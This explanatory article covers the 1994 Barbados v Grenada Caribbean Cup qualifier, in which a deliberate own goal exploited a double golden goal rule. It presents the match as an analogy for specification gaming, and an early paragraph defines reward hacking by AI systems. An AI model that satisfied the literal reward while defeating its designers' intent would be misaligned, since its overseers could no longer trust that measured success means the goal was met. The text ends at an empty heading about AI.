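# The deliberate own goal in Barbados v Grenada (1994) as an example of specification gaming

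## The tournament rule and the group table before the match

On 27 January 1994, Barbados and Grenada played a football qualifier for the Caribbean Cup under rules that counted a winning goal in extra time as two goals. Barbados needed to win by two but led only 2–1 with about three minutes left, so one of its defenders deliberately scored an own goal to level the score and force extra time. Grenada then tried to score in either net and failed, and Barbados won in extra time and qualified.

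People who study AI might cite the match as a case of specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal specification (the stated rule, score or reward used to judge behaviour) without achieving the outcome its author intended. When an AI system does this with the reward that trains or scores it, this is usually called reward hacking. The football case is easy to check because the rule fits in a sentence, and readers can work out by hand why the own goal made sense, mostly from the group table before kick-off.

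The record is thin. The most useful document is RSSSF's *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994*, a page of results and tables in an online archive of football statistics, but it does not reproduce the tournament regulations. *When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and Lenten, 2016), a survey of sporting rules with unwanted consequences, gives a longer account of the match. It dates the match to 25 January and places it in St George's, the capital of Grenada, which is probably a mistake. RSSSF gives the date as 27 January, as does *Was Zidane honest or well-informed?* (2017), a paper on perverse incentives in football tournaments. Grenada played Puerto Rico on 25 January. Simon Gardiner's textbook *Sports Law* (2005), quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, places the match in the National Stadium in Bridgetown, Barbados.

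### The format

Trinidad and Tobago, as hosts, and Martinique, as holders, went straight to the final stage. According to RSSSF, the other entrants played in six groups, and one team from each went through. Planet Football's *When Barbados & Grenada both tried to score deliberate own-goals* has five groups, but eight teams played in the final stage, and the sum only works with six. (The sixth group shrank to a single match after Cuba withdrew, which may explain the miscount.)

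Group 1 consisted of Barbados, Grenada and Puerto Rico. Each team played the other two once, and all three matches took place in Bridgetown over five days, according to These Football Times' *The day scoring own goals was the only way to win*. A win earned three points, and goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) separated teams that finished level on points. Only the group winner advanced.

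### The rule and what it was for

A match that was level after 90 minutes went through the following steps:

1. The result could not stand as a draw. The teams had to play on until one of them won.
2. They played up to 30 minutes of sudden-death extra time, in which the first goal, the golden goal, ended the match at once.
3. The organisers entered that golden goal in the group table as two goals.
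4. If nobody scored in extra time, a penalty shoot-out decided the winner.

The third step is the double golden goal rule, which counted a golden goal as two goals. One goal was already enough to win the match, so the doubling affected only goal difference. Goal difference mattered only when teams finished level on points.

The exact wording of the regulation survives only in secondhand accounts, which differ. In RSSSF's footnote, sudden-death goals count double in the columns for goals scored and conceded. In the passage of *Sports Law* that Snopes quotes, a match decided by sudden death was "deemed to be the equivalent of a 2-0 victory". A sudden-death goal at 0–0 gives a 2–0 result under both versions, but at 2–2 it gives 4–2 under the footnote's version and 2–0 under the textbook's. The final table supports the footnote. Barbados finished with four goals scored and three conceded, and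 since it had lost its first match 1–0, the organisers must have recorded its second as 4–2. The margin is two goals under either version, so the discrepancy doesn't affect who qualified.

A third version circulated by e-mail. In the copy that Snopes collected in 2000, a win in a penalty shoot-out counted as a 2–0 victory, and Barbados qualified on penalties. According to the results, Barbados instead won with a golden goal, without a shoot-out.

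It is much less clear why the organisers wanted the rule. *Sports Law* attributes it to "the competition committee" and gives its purpose as ensuring a result. These Football Times identifies the organiser as the Caribbean Football Union, and neither source names a person. Ensuring a result explains only part of the rule, because extra time and penalties would have produced a winner every time even if the golden goal had counted once. Either the doubling had some other purpose or nobody thought its purpose through.

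The reasons the accounts give for the doubling are guesses, or at least unsourced. In his video lecture on perverse incentives, *When scoring an own goal is the only way to win*, Lenten describes the rule as "supposed to reward teams for winning close matches", and his survey with Kendall gives the same motive. These Football Times calls the thinking "rather vague" and presumes that the organisers wanted to stress that the goal was golden and to reward the winners of tight games. Planet Football suggests that the doubling would in theory have encouraged teams to attack in extra time instead of waiting for penalties, at a time when FIFA, football's world governing body, was keen to experiment with tournament rules.

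Planet Football's guess at least addresses a known problem. Kendall and Lenten point out that golden goals in general can make teams cautious, because a side that concedes gets no chance to equalise. But the doubling increased the loss from conceding as much as the gain from scoring, so it would not obviously have made teams bolder. The idea that the rule was a reward for winning close matches is also odd, because a team that needed extra time to win 1–0 came out with a better goal difference than a team that won 1–0 inside 90 minutes.

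This uncertainty matters somewhat for the comparison with AI, because the definition of specification gaming depends partly on what the specification's author intended. It probably matters little for the own goal, because the committee almost certainly didn't want teams to shoot at their own net, whatever its reason for doubling the golden goal.

### The table and the two-goal requirement

Puerto Rico beat Barbados 1–0 on 23 January, according to both RSSSF and *Barbados v Puerto Rico, 23 January 1994*, an entry in 11v11's results database. Two days later Grenada beat Puerto Rico with a golden goal after a goalless 90 minutes. 11v11's *Puerto Rico v Grenada, 25 January 1994* lists the score on the pitch, 1–0 after extra time, but the group table recorded it as 2–0. The standings before the last match were as follows.

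| Team | Points | Goal difference | Goals for and against | Matches so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada | 3 | +2 | 2–0 | beat Puerto Rico |
| Puerto Rico | 3 | −1 | 1–2 | beat Barbados, lost to Grenada |
| Barbados | 0 | −1 | 0–1 | lost to Puerto Rico |

If Grenada won the last match, it would have six points and first place. If Barbados won, all three teams would have three points, and goal difference would decide the group. Suppose Barbados won by *m* goals. Its goal difference would rise from −1 to *m* − 1, and Grenada's would fall from +2 to 2 − *m*. Barbados would finish above Grenada only if

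*m* − 1 > 2 − *m*, that is, 2*m* > 3.

Barbados had to win by at least two goals to qualify. A one-goal win would leave Barbados with a goal difference of 0 and Grenada with +1, so Grenada would qualify. A two-goal win would put Barbados on +1 and Grenada on 0. Because goals come in whole numbers, no winning margin could leave the two teams level on goal difference, so the organisers would not need a further tie-break.

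The same formulas show that Puerto Rico was already out, which left Barbados and Grenada competing for one place. If Barbados won, its goal difference and Grenada's would add up to (*m* − 1) + (2 − *m*) = 1 whatever the margin. Two whole numbers that add up to 1 cannot both be below 1, so at least one of the two teams would finish on +1 or better, ahead of Puerto Rico's −1. If Barbados did not win, Grenada would pass Puerto Rico on points.

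The two-goal margin could come from ordinary play, or from a single golden goal after a level 90 minutes. A penalty shoot-out would almost certainly not have been enough. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from Group 3, where Guyana and French Guiana drew 1–1 and French Guiana won the shoot-out 5–4. French Guiana also lost to Suriname by a golden goal, which was recorded as 2–0. Those scores total one goal scored and three conceded, but RSSSF's table lists French Guiana with two scored and three conceded. Guyana's record likewise has one more goal conceded than its matches account for. The shoot-out win seems to have added one goal to the winner's total. The table also gives each side one point, as for a draw, even though every match was required to have a winner.

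This is only one match, and RSSSF's compiler marks the extra goal with an exclamation mark and a question mark, but on any reading of it, a shoot-out win over Grenada would not have been enough for Barbados. If the organisers had recorded the win as a draw, Barbados would have finished with one point and Grenada with four. If they had given Barbados three points and one extra goal, it would have counted as a one-goal win, and Grenada would have qualified on goal difference. Barbados would have gone through only under the rule in the e-mail, which awarded a 2–0 win to the team that won on penalties. So extra time would give Barbados 30 minutes to score once, and it would be eliminated if it did not.

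### How the rule had already shaped the group

Barbados was still in the competition because every match had to have a winner. These Football Times notes that if Grenada and Puerto Rico had drawn after their goalless 90 minutes, Puerto Rico would have had four points, and Barbados, with none and one match to play, could not have caught it.

The doubling instead gave Grenada a goal difference of +2 for a match it had won by one goal. It also lowered Puerto Rico's goal difference by one, but that didn't help Barbados. The table below compares the final group standings with Grenada's win entered as 2–0 and as 1–0, if Barbados had won the last match 2–1, the score just before the own goal. All three teams have three points in both cases.

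| Team | Goals for and against, Grenada's earlier win entered as 2–0 | Goal difference | Goals for and against, the same win entered as 1–0 | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada | 3–2 | +1 | 2–2 | 0 |
| Barbados | 2–2 | 0 | 2–2 | 0 |
| Puerto Rico | 1–2 | −1 | 1–1 | 0 |

With the doubled goal, a 2–1 win for Barbados sends Grenada through. If that goal counts only once, the two teams are level on points, goal difference and goals scored. The same is true of any one-goal win by Barbados, because a score of *k* + 1 to *k* leaves both teams with *k* + 1 goals scored and *k* + 1 conceded. At 1–0, Puerto Rico would also have been level with them, with all three teams on one goal scored and one conceded. Neither RSSSF nor Kendall and Lenten record which tiebreaker the organisers would have used next. A 2–1 win would have been enough for Barbados if the tiebreaker had been the result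 between the two teams, and a drawing of lots would at least have given Barbados a chance.

Without the double golden goal rule, Barbados would still have needed a two-goal win to be certain of finishing first on goal difference, but a one-goal lead would not have meant certain elimination. Under the rule it did, which is why Barbados had so little to lose by giving up the lead. The rule had therefore affected the last match before it began, by turning a possible tie into a clear advantage for Grenada. It also let Barbados overcome that advantage with one goal if the score was level after 90 minutes.

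## The last minutes of the match and the incentives at each score

Barbados went 2–0 up against Grenada, the margin it needed. (All scores here give Barbados first.) Swissinfo's *The weirdest match ever?* describes this as an early lead, but according to Gardiner's *Sports Law*, as quoted by Snopes, Barbados reached 2–0 midway through the second half. None of the accounts names the scorers.

Grenada scored in the 83rd minute to make it 2–1. Gardiner says it was an own goal by a Barbadian defender. Kendall and Lenten, These Football Times and Planet Football all credit the goal to Grenada without describing it. Gardiner describes this goal and the deliberate one separately, so he probably didn't confuse the two. If he is right, and neither of Barbados's first two goals was an own goal, Barbadian players scored all five goals in the match. The 83rd-minute goal put Grenada in the qualifying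 place with seven minutes left.

### Who qualified at each score

A team's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the other team is doing. For each score, the table shows who would have qualified if that score had stood at the end of 90 minutes, and each team's best response with a few minutes left.

| Score | Who qualifies | Barbados's best response | Grenada's best response |
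|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | Barbados | Protect the two-goal lead | Score in Barbados's net |
| 2–1 | Grenada | Score in Grenada's net or, late on, in its own | Prevent a goal in either net |
| 2–2 | Undecided, extra time follows | Prevent a goal in either net | Score in either net |
| 3–2 | Grenada | Score in Grenada's net or, late on, in its own | Prevent a goal in either net |
| 2–3 | Grenada | Score in Grenada's net to force extra time | Protect the lead |

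In an ordinary match, a bigger lead is never worse for the team that has it. Here a two-goal lead qualified Barbados and a one-goal lead eliminated it, but a level score kept it in the competition by sending the match to extra time. At 2–1, a goal at either end would therefore help Barbados. Grenada was losing but would qualify if the score stayed the same, so it wanted no more goals, not even a late equaliser.

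Grenada should therefore have been guarding Barbados's net as well as its own from about the 85th minute, but it apparently didn't think of this. These Football Times reports that Grenada retreated into an "ultra-defensive formation", which was sensible against a normal attack but left Barbados free to score in its own net.

Grenada could have reached the score in the 3–2 row by scoring an own goal. Barbados would then have led by only one goal, as it had at 2–1, and would have had the same reason to score in its own net again. In principle, the teams could have kept trading own goals until the referee stopped the match.

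### The own goal

Barbados tried for a few minutes to score a third goal but failed. In the 87th minute, the defender Terry Sealy (some accounts spell it Sealey) and his team-mate Horace Stoute passed the ball to each other in front of their own net, and Sealy then shot it in. These Football Times says they were passing to use up time. It isn't clear whether the players or the bench had the idea for the own goal.

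Gardiner calls Stoute a defender and describes Sealy shooting past "his own goalkeeper", which implies that the goalkeeper was a third player. These Football Times and Planet Football both identify Stoute as the goalkeeper, almost certainly correctly. He played in goal throughout his career, including for Livingston in Scotland, where his spell began later in 1994. The caption to a still from the match in Lost Media Wiki's *Barbados 4–2 Grenada (partially found soccer match footage; 1994)* also describes a defender exchanging passes with the goalkeeper.

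*Was Zidane honest or well-informed?* explains the own goal as a way to get much more time in which to win by two. That is correct, but the extra time was useful only because a golden goal counted double. A golden goal that counted once could not have given Barbados a two-goal win. Under the doubling rule, Barbados needed one more goal whether the score was 2–1 or 2–2, and Sealy's own goal gave them another 30 minutes to score it. However, they first had to get through the rest of normal time without a goal at either end, and then score before Grenada did.

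### An illustrative model

A simple model can roughly estimate how good this exchange was. It assumes that each team scores at random at a constant average rate of 1.5 goals per 90 minutes, or one per hour. This rate is not an estimate of how good the two teams were.

If Barbados keeps attacking at 2–1 with three minutes left, it expects to score 3/60 = 0.05 goals in that time. Its chance of scoring at least once is

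1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.049.

In extra time, the two teams together expect one goal in 30 minutes. The chance that somebody scores is 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.632, and each team is equally likely to be first. Barbados therefore gets the golden goal with probability

½ × (1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 0.316.

Barbados reaches extra time only if the score stays at 2–2. Call the chance of that *h*. The own goal is the better choice if

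0.316 × *h* > 0.049, that is, *h* > 0.15 or so.

So the own goal was slightly better than carrying on as before if Barbados thought it had even a one-in-six chance of keeping the score at 2–2.

Grenada would probably have found it hard to push *h* below that level. Suppose Grenada attacks Barbados's net at the normal rate of one goal per hour and can also score own goals. For the chance of three goalless minutes to fall to 0.15, it would have to score own goals about once every 100 seconds, roughly 36 times the normal scoring rate. A team might manage that if nobody were trying to stop it, but Barbados was trying to stop Grenada.

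The result does not depend much on the assumed scoring rate. The 20 qualifiers for which RSSSF gives a score averaged about four and a half goals each, although a few one-sided matches, including a 12–0, raised the average. The break-even value of *h* rises to about 0.19 if each team scores 2.25 goals per 90 minutes, which matches that average, and falls to about 0.13 if each team scores one.

The first calculation ignores the possibility that Grenada equalises by accident at 2–1, which would give Barbados extra time without an own goal. Including this at the normal scoring rate raises Barbados's chance without an own goal to about 0.06, and the break-even value to 0.19. That rate is probably too high, since Grenada had stopped attacking.

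The model also treats extra time as an even contest, but Grenada could have defended for the full 30 minutes, because a shoot-out would almost certainly have sent it through. Grenada was already defending at 2–1, though, so its caution would have reduced Barbados's chances under both options. If Barbados scores at half the normal rate throughout and Grenada never attacks, Barbados's chances are about 0.025 from three more minutes at 2–1 and 0.22 from extra time. The break-even value then drops to 0.11, which makes the own goal look slightly better.

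RSSSF lists six qualifiers that went to extra time, and five ended with a golden goal. The model predicts about four. Six matches are far too few to test the model, but they suggest that Barbados could reasonably expect a goal in extra time.

### Why a late own goal was better than an early one

Barbados could have scored an own goal in the 84th minute, but waiting was better because it gave Barbados time to look for an ordinary third goal, which would have qualified it without the risk of levelling the score. Waiting also left Grenada less time to respond once the score was 2–2.

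The table below adds to the model the assumption that, at 2–2, Grenada scores in one net or the other at a rate of once every five minutes, twelve times the normal rate for a team.

| Minutes left at 2–1 | Chance of qualifying by attacking until the end | Chance of qualifying by scoring an own goal at once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

Under these assumptions, an own goal straight after Grenada's 83rd-minute goal would have been a mistake. The two options are about equal with six minutes left, and by the 87th minute the own goal is more than three times as good.

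In theory, the best plan is to attack until the last few seconds and then score the own goal. Starting with three minutes left, and assuming that Grenada only defends, this would give Barbados a 0.35 probability of qualifying. The plan would be hard to carry out because Barbados would need the ball near its own net at the right moment, and the players could not know exactly when the referee would end the half. Grenada might also have worked out the plan and sent someone to guard Barbados's net.

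Sealy and Stoute seem to have compromised by passing to each other for a while before the shot. Planet Football points out that this still left Grenada three minutes plus any added time. They could perhaps have waited longer, but a Grenadian player might have closed them down.

### Why Grenada could not score in either net

At 2–2 Grenada wanted a goal at either end. It failed to get one, probably for several reasons, even though an own goal seems easy to score and Sealy had just scored one deliberately.

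Grenada did not have the ball when play restarted after the own goal. Under Law 8 of the Laws of the Game, the team that concedes a goal takes the kick-off, and an own goal counts for the opponent, so Barbados kicked off. Kendall and Lenten write that the Grenada players "headed straight for their own net from the re-start". They may have run back towards their own net, but they cannot have taken the ball there directly from the kick-off, because they had to win it first. Barbados gained from every second it kept possession, but the accounts don't record how long it did so.

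Barbados also had the advantage of surprise. Grenada was not expecting Barbados to score an own goal, but by the time Grenada tried the same thing, Barbados knew what was coming. Gardiner says that Sealy anticipated the response and stood beside the Grenada goalkeeper, and These Football Times also places him there. Since Law 8 requires all players to be in their own half at a kick-off, he must have run there after the restart. According to Kendall and Lenten, half of the Barbados players defended Grenada's net while the others defended their own.

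Accounts differ on how quickly Grenada reacted. Kendall and Lenten say that the players "quickly worked out" what to do. Gardiner says they were "momentarily stunned by the goal" and "realised too late what was happening", and These Football Times also reports that they did not understand at first. With only about three minutes left, even a short delay mattered. The eleven players also had to agree on a direction, and their coach, James Clarkson, complained afterwards that they had not known which net to attack.

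The Laws made Barbados's unusual defending easier than it might appear. Sealy could stand next to the opposing goalkeeper when Grenada had the ball, because a player in an offside position commits an offence only if he becomes involved when a team-mate plays the ball. A team also cannot score an own goal directly from its own free kick, goal kick or throw-in, so Grenada could not wait for a stoppage and put the ball straight into its own net. Barbados would therefore have risked little by committing a foul near Grenada's net. Grenada could not have scored an own goal directly from the free kick, and referees award penalties only for fouls that a team commits in its own penalty area. None of the accounts mentions any such fouls.

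Barbados had one disadvantage at Grenada's end, because the Grenada goalkeeper could use his hands and the Barbados players could not. If he had got hold of the ball, he could have carried it over his own line unless someone blocked him. This is presumably why Sealy stood where he did.

### The golden goal

The score was still 2–2 after 90 minutes, and extra time restored the usual incentives. A goal in Grenada's net would now end the match and eliminate Grenada, so Grenada no longer had any reason to score an own goal. Barbados no longer had a reason to score one either.

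After about four minutes, Thorne scored for Barbados and put them through. Kendall and Lenten put the goal in the 94th minute, which matches Gardiner's timing. These Football Times reports that Thorne shot from a tight angle. Gardiner describes "scenes of celebration and laughter" in the stadium, whereas These Football Times suggests that the crowd was not entirely comfortable celebrating.

### How reliable the record is

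The score was 3–2 on the pitch and 4–2 in the group table, and writers use both. 11v11's *Barbados v Grenada, 27 January 1994* and RSSSF list it as 3–2 after extra time, while These Football Times gives the score as going from 2–2 to 4–2. Anyone who knows that Barbados needed a two-goal win and then reads "3–2" could reasonably conclude that Grenada qualified.

11v11 and National Football Teams' *Barbados vs. Grenada 1994-01-02* both place the match in Bridgetown on 27 January, which conflicts with the date and venue that Kendall and Lenten give. 11v11 lists Ali Black as the referee. National Football Teams also lists a goalless draw between the teams in Bridgetown on 2 January. That match, if it took place, was not part of this qualifying group, which began three weeks later.

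The evidence for the details of the last few minutes is weaker. Several later accounts follow Gardiner's passage closely, even in placing Sealy beside the goalkeeper, so they probably should not count as independent evidence. Gardiner was writing eleven years after the match, whereas *The Times* published Andrew Longmore's report, "Absurd Cup Rule Obscures Football's Final Goal", on 1 February 1994, and *The Guardian* ran an item four days later.

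Lost Media Wiki reports that fragments of film are available online but that no full recording has surfaced. According to the wiki, local television presumably broadcast the match, but it is unclear who might still have a copy. A full recording would show who scored Grenada's first goal and whether Grenada ever came close to scoring in its own net.

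## How the match was judged, retold and studied

Snopes quotes a passage of *Sports Law* in which James Clarkson, Grenada's coach, says that he feels cheated, that whoever wrote the rules "must be a candidate for the madhouse", and that nobody should play football with so many confused players on the field. He adds that in football you score against your opponents to win, not for them. He does not mention that the same rule had given Grenada an extra goal two days earlier.

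### FIFA's response and the end of the rule

FIFA did not punish Barbados. Kendall and Lenten write that the team was "striving for the best outcome conditional upon the prevailing rules", but they cite no FIFA ruling, so it isn't clear whether this was FIFA's reason or their own. The 42, an Irish sports website, writes that FIFA punished neither team and also points to what the teams were attempting. László Csató, a Hungarian researcher who has written many papers on badly designed tournaments, suggests in *When UEFA rules had inspired unfair behavior on the field* (2019) that FIFA may have been lenient because the match harmed no innocent third team.

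FIFA does not seem to have published a decision, so its reason is known only from later accounts. Barbados was not expelled and went on to play in the final stage.

Kendall and Lenten also write that nobody ever used the rule again. The organisers had dropped it by the final stage of the same tournament, where, according to RSSSF, five of the twelve group matches ended level and stood as draws. Barbados drew two, lost one and went out. The semi-finals still used sudden death, but goal difference didn't matter there. The organisers may have dropped the rule because of the Barbados match, or they may have intended it only for the qualifiers.

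RSSSF marks five qualifying matches as settled by a doubled goal, and only one of them is known to have gone wrong. The rule was riskier than that record suggests, because Group 1 was the only group in which goal difference decided first place. In the three other groups with a doubled goal, the winner finished at least three points clear in RSSSF's tables, so the doubling could not have changed who went through. One of these three groups has a missing result and a cancelled match.

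### How the story changed

An inaccurate version was circulating by e-mail within a week. Morris (1994), in *a kick in the grass*, repeats a story he had heard on the radio the night before and assures readers that it is "completely true". Someone had forwarded his message by 2 February, and it reached a humour list at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two days later. His version already contains the mistaken rule about penalties, and it places the match "last weekend", although 27 January was a Thursday.

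The copy that Snopes collected in 2000 repeats much of Morris's wording but adds details. Morris describes one team defending its opponents' net, which is roughly what happened. In the 2000 copy, both teams do this, and goalkeepers try to throw the ball into their own nets. These changes make the scene funnier but less logical, because Barbados had no reason to score a second own goal at 2–2.

The own goal would also have made sense under the rule in the e-mail. If a level match had gone straight to penalties and each team had an even chance, Barbados would have had a 0.5 chance of qualifying after holding on at 2–2, compared with 0.316 under the real rule in the previous section's model. The legend misstates the rule but still gives Barbados the same kind of incentive, which may be why it survived so long.

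Gardiner's account replaced penalties with the golden goal, and a blog post, *Own goal to win game?*, spread his text further. His text and the e-mail both contain the phrase "2-0 victory", so they may go back to the same early news report.

More recent writers tend to use the match as a lesson. The mathematician Kit Yates, in *Losing to Win*, describes it accurately and calls it a "stunning example of a perverse incentive". He compares it to the story that a bounty on cobras in British India led people to breed them.

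### Teams that did not escape punishment

Four years later FIFA took a much harder line on a deliberate own goal. Thailand and Indonesia met on 31 August 1998 in a South-East Asian championship, when both had already qualified for the semi-finals. The group winner would play the hosts, Vietnam, and the runner-up would play Singapore, who looked easier to beat. With the score at 2–2 after 90 minutes, Mursyid Effendi of Indonesia deliberately put the ball in his own net. According to *Was Zidane honest or well-informed?*, the Thai players tried to stop him. Kendall and Lenten report that FIFA fined both teams $40,000 for "violating the spirit of the game". Effendi was banned from domestic football for a year and from internationals for life.

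At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified four women's badminton pairs, two from South Korea and one each from China and Indonesia, for trying to lose group matches. The pairs wanted a better position in the knockout draw. In one group, the pair that finished second could not meet a strong Chinese pair before the final.

The cricket case is closer to Barbados, because the team was trying to qualify. On 24 May 1979 Somerset needed only to avoid a heavy defeat by Worcestershire. Its captain, Brian Rose, ended his team's innings after one over, with one run scored. Worcestershire passed that total in ten balls, and the whole match took 18 minutes, including a ten-minute break. Rose had checked beforehand with the Test and County Cricket Board that this was legal. The board's disciplinary committee still voted 17–1 to expel Somerset, and Somerset voted in favour. Glamorgan's match was washed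 out, so Somerset would have qualified even after an ordinary heavy defeat.

Two comparable football cases went unpunished. In 1982, West Germany led Austria 1–0, a score that would send both teams through and eliminate Algeria, and the teams more or less stopped playing. At the 2018 World Cup, Japan did much the same while losing 1–0 to Poland. SABC News explains that Japan was level with Senegal on points, goal difference and goals scored, and was protecting its better disciplinary record. FIFA said the next day that it had no plan to change the rules.

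| Case | What the team wanted | Third team that lost its place | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados, 1994 | A two-goal win, to qualify | None | None |
| Indonesia, 1998 | A defeat, for an easier opponent | None | Fines and bans |
| Badminton pairs, 2012 | Defeats, for a better draw | None | Disqualification |
| Somerset, 1979 | A narrow defeat, to qualify | None | Expulsion |
| West Germany and Austria, 1982 | A 1–0 result, to qualify | Algeria | None |
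| Japan, 2018 | A 1–0 defeat without more bookings, to qualify | Senegal | None |

Harm to a third team doesn't explain well who gets punished. No third team lost its place in any of the three punished cases, and the two cases with a clear victim went unpunished. Csató's point still works as a moral argument for leniency, but it probably doesn't describe what sports authorities do.

Whether a team was trying to advance is a better guide to which teams were punished, although Somerset is a counterexample. Whether the team was trying to win the match seems more accurate still. Barbados gave up a lead because it needed a bigger win, while all three punished sides set out to lose. Visibility may matter too, since West Germany, Austria and Japan did very little, which is harder to punish than a shot into one's own net. These are only six cases from three sports, judged by different authorities,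 so they don't establish a rule.

### When tournaments reward playing badly

Researchers call a tournament incentive compatible if no team can gain by playing worse. Csató (2019), in *On the design of multi-stage tournaments when some results are carried over*, finds three reasons why a team might prefer to lose. It might get a better pick of new players next season, it might face an easier opponent in a later round, or badly designed rules might make it strictly better off. He treats the last reason as the most serious and gives the Barbados match as perhaps the most famous example.

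Csató considers it less serious when a team seeks an easier opponent, because the gain is only an expected one. But the own goal also gave Barbados only a chance of qualifying, so the case doesn't fit this distinction perfectly. It is still striking because Barbados gave up a winning position that was worth almost nothing.

The best-known theoretical result concerns two competitions that fill places in the same tournament. Dagaev and Sonin (2013) illustrate it with two leagues that each send their winner to an international tournament. If one team wins both leagues, the spare place goes to the runner-up in the first. Suppose A has won the first league, with B second, and A and C are competing for the second. B qualifies if it loses its last match in the second league to A, because A then wins both leagues. If B beats A, C wins the second league and B doesn't qualify.

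European football had a similar rule. When a country's cup winner qualified for the Champions League through its league position, the losing cup finalist took the vacant place in the Europa League, the second-tier competition. A losing finalist could therefore gain by losing a league match to the cup winner. Dagaev and Sonin propose giving every vacant place to a team from the league. UEFA, the European governing body, announced in September 2013 that losing finalists would no longer receive a place. *Misaligned incentives in sports* (2024) lists the Europa League rule among several flawed UEFA designs, and Csató found the same flaw in Champions League qualification between 2016 and 2019.

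Dagaev and Sonin also write that within a single tournament, no reasonable ranking rule can make a team better off by losing instead of winning. Barbados gained from an own goal within a single group because of how the organisers turned the score after 90 minutes into an entry in the table. A one-goal lead became a one-goal win, but a level score could still lead to a two-goal win. The ranking rule itself, points and then goal difference, was reasonable, so the match doesn't contradict their claim.

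Another standard safeguard, letting only one team qualify from a group, was already in place in Barbados's group and did not prevent the own goal. Csató and Gyimesi (2026), in *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments*, cite a result by Vong that tournaments with several stages can always invite manipulation if more than one team qualifies from a group.

Csató has looked for real matches in which similar incentives could have hurt a third team. On the last day of the 2011–12 Dutch season, Heerenveen was never worse off losing to Feyenoord than drawing, and in one scenario, which occurred, it was better off. Heerenveen lost 3–2, and an equaliser would have sent PSV Eindhoven into the Champions League and Heerenveen into a play-off. Csató doesn't show that Heerenveen lost on purpose, and the betting odds did not seem to anticipate it.

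His handball example is more suggestive. At the 2014 European Championship, Poland had reason to beat Russia by no more than three goals, because a bigger win might have eliminated Russia and left Poland with two fewer points in the next round. Poland led by five with eight minutes left but won by two, and Serbia went out instead of Russia.

The case closest to Barbados is France against Israel on 15 November 1995, in qualifying for Euro 1996. France was leading 2–0 in the 89th minute and was certain to finish second in its group. The six best of the eight runners-up qualified directly, and the ranking of runners-up ignored results against the teams in fifth and sixth place. Two French own goals would have lifted Israel from fifth to fourth, above Poland. France's matches against Israel would then have counted in place of those against Poland:

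- With a 2–0 win, France had 10 points and goals of 8–2 among the runners-up.
- With a 2–2 draw, it would have had 10 points and goals of 9–3.

The points and goal difference are the same, but the draw gives France one more goal scored, which was the next tie-breaker. France did not score the own goals, which would not have changed who qualified. Csató (2020), in *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems*, sets three conditions for a worthwhile manipulation: it must improve the team's record among the runners-up, leave its place in the group unchanged and actually help it qualify. The French case met only the first two. It is a good example of a flawed rule, but France had much less reason to exploit the rule than Barbados, which faced elimination.

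Kendall and Lenten advise organisers to run through scenarios before adopting a rule, especially close matches that decide who advances, and perhaps to run simulations. They admit this is easy to say in hindsight. A simulation in which every team always attacks the opponents' net would still have missed the problem. To find it, someone would have had to check, at each score, whether conceding a goal could help a team.

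Recent match models don't automatically check for this. Csató and Gyimesi compare how much a team's chance of qualifying rises if it scores with how much it falls if it concedes. At 2–1 in the last seconds, conceding would have raised Barbados's chance from zero to about 0.32, so its "loss" would have been about −0.32. Their model would classify Barbados as a team that should attack, although the minus sign would be a clear warning to an organiser.

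### The 2026 World Cup

Recent work has focused on a different problem, where both teams benefit from the same result. The 2026 World Cup had 12 groups of four, and the eight best third-placed teams advanced along with the top two in each group. AFP noted in *Ghosts of Gijon linger as new World Cup format encourages collusion* (2026) that four points would almost certainly be enough to advance, which made a draw convenient for both sides in several final matches. Teams in the later groups also knew more precisely what they needed. Csató and Gyimesi cite simulations by Medina in which uncompetitive final group games nearly doubled between the 2022 and 2026 tournaments, mainly because of the third-place rule and the use of head-to-head results to break ties.

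At the 2026 World Cup, Austria and Algeria met on 27 June knowing that a draw would send both through, while a win for either would let Iran in. SuperSport's *Austria and Algeria reach World Cup knockouts after thriller* (2026) reports that the teams appeared to have settled for a draw near the end. Then Riyad Mahrez put Algeria 3–2 up in stoppage time, and Austria equalised moments later. Skretta (2026) notes in *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw* that third place gave Algeria a potentially easier opponent, Switzerland, while second-placed Austria got Spain, the European champions. So Mahrez scored when his team had little to gain from winning and perhaps something to lose. Such incentives make some behaviour more likely, but players do not always follow them.

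Other papers examine tie-breakers and tournament formats. *Incentivizing Harm* (2025) warns that ranking tied teams by their disciplinary records could endanger players if both teams would rather finish second. *Double elimination formats for a 64-team FIFA World Cup* (2026) proposes replacing the group stage with a knockout in which losers get a second chance, to remove the opportunity for collusion. Collusion was not the problem in Bridgetown, where no result suited both teams because only one could qualify.

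### Two repairs

Csató quotes an international basketball rule that disallows any basket a player deliberately scores against his own team. The rule applied at the 2014 Asian Games, when a Philippine player shot at his own basket against Kazakhstan to force overtime and win by a larger margin. A similar rule in football would require referees to judge intent, which Sealy could have disguised by pretending to misplace a back-pass.

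Changing the reward for a level score avoids that difficulty. Two such changes can be tested by rerunning the match model from 2–1 with three minutes left and the group table unchanged.

If a golden goal counts as one goal, the own goal gains Barbados nothing, because it would still be eliminated after a 3–2 win. Barbados should instead keep attacking, which gives it about a 0.049 chance of advancing.

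The other change is to play a full 30 minutes of ordinary extra time, with every goal counting once. Barbados would then have to outscore Grenada by two in extra time. With each team expecting half a goal, the chance of this is about 0.059, and most of it comes from a 2–0 score in that half-hour. If *h* is again the chance that 2–2 holds until the end of normal time, the own goal pays only if

0.0592 × *h* > 0.0488, that is, *h* > 0.82 or so.

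Under the real rule the threshold was about 0.15. For *h* to reach 0.82, Grenada, attacking both nets, would have to score less often than about once every 15 minutes. At the rate assumed earlier of one goal every five minutes, *h* would be about 0.55, and the own goal in the 87th minute would have been a mistake.

This change reduces the incentive without removing it. With one minute left, Barbados would have a chance of qualifying of about 0.017 from attacking and 0.048 from an own goal. Under these assumptions, with ordinary extra time the own goal becomes worthwhile a little over two minutes before the end, instead of about six.

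Extra time was therefore part of the flaw, along with the rule that a golden goal counted double. If the organisers had let a draw stand after 90 minutes, 2–2 would have sent Grenada through, and Barbados would have had no reason to score an own goal.

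## How well the match illustrates specification gaming in AI

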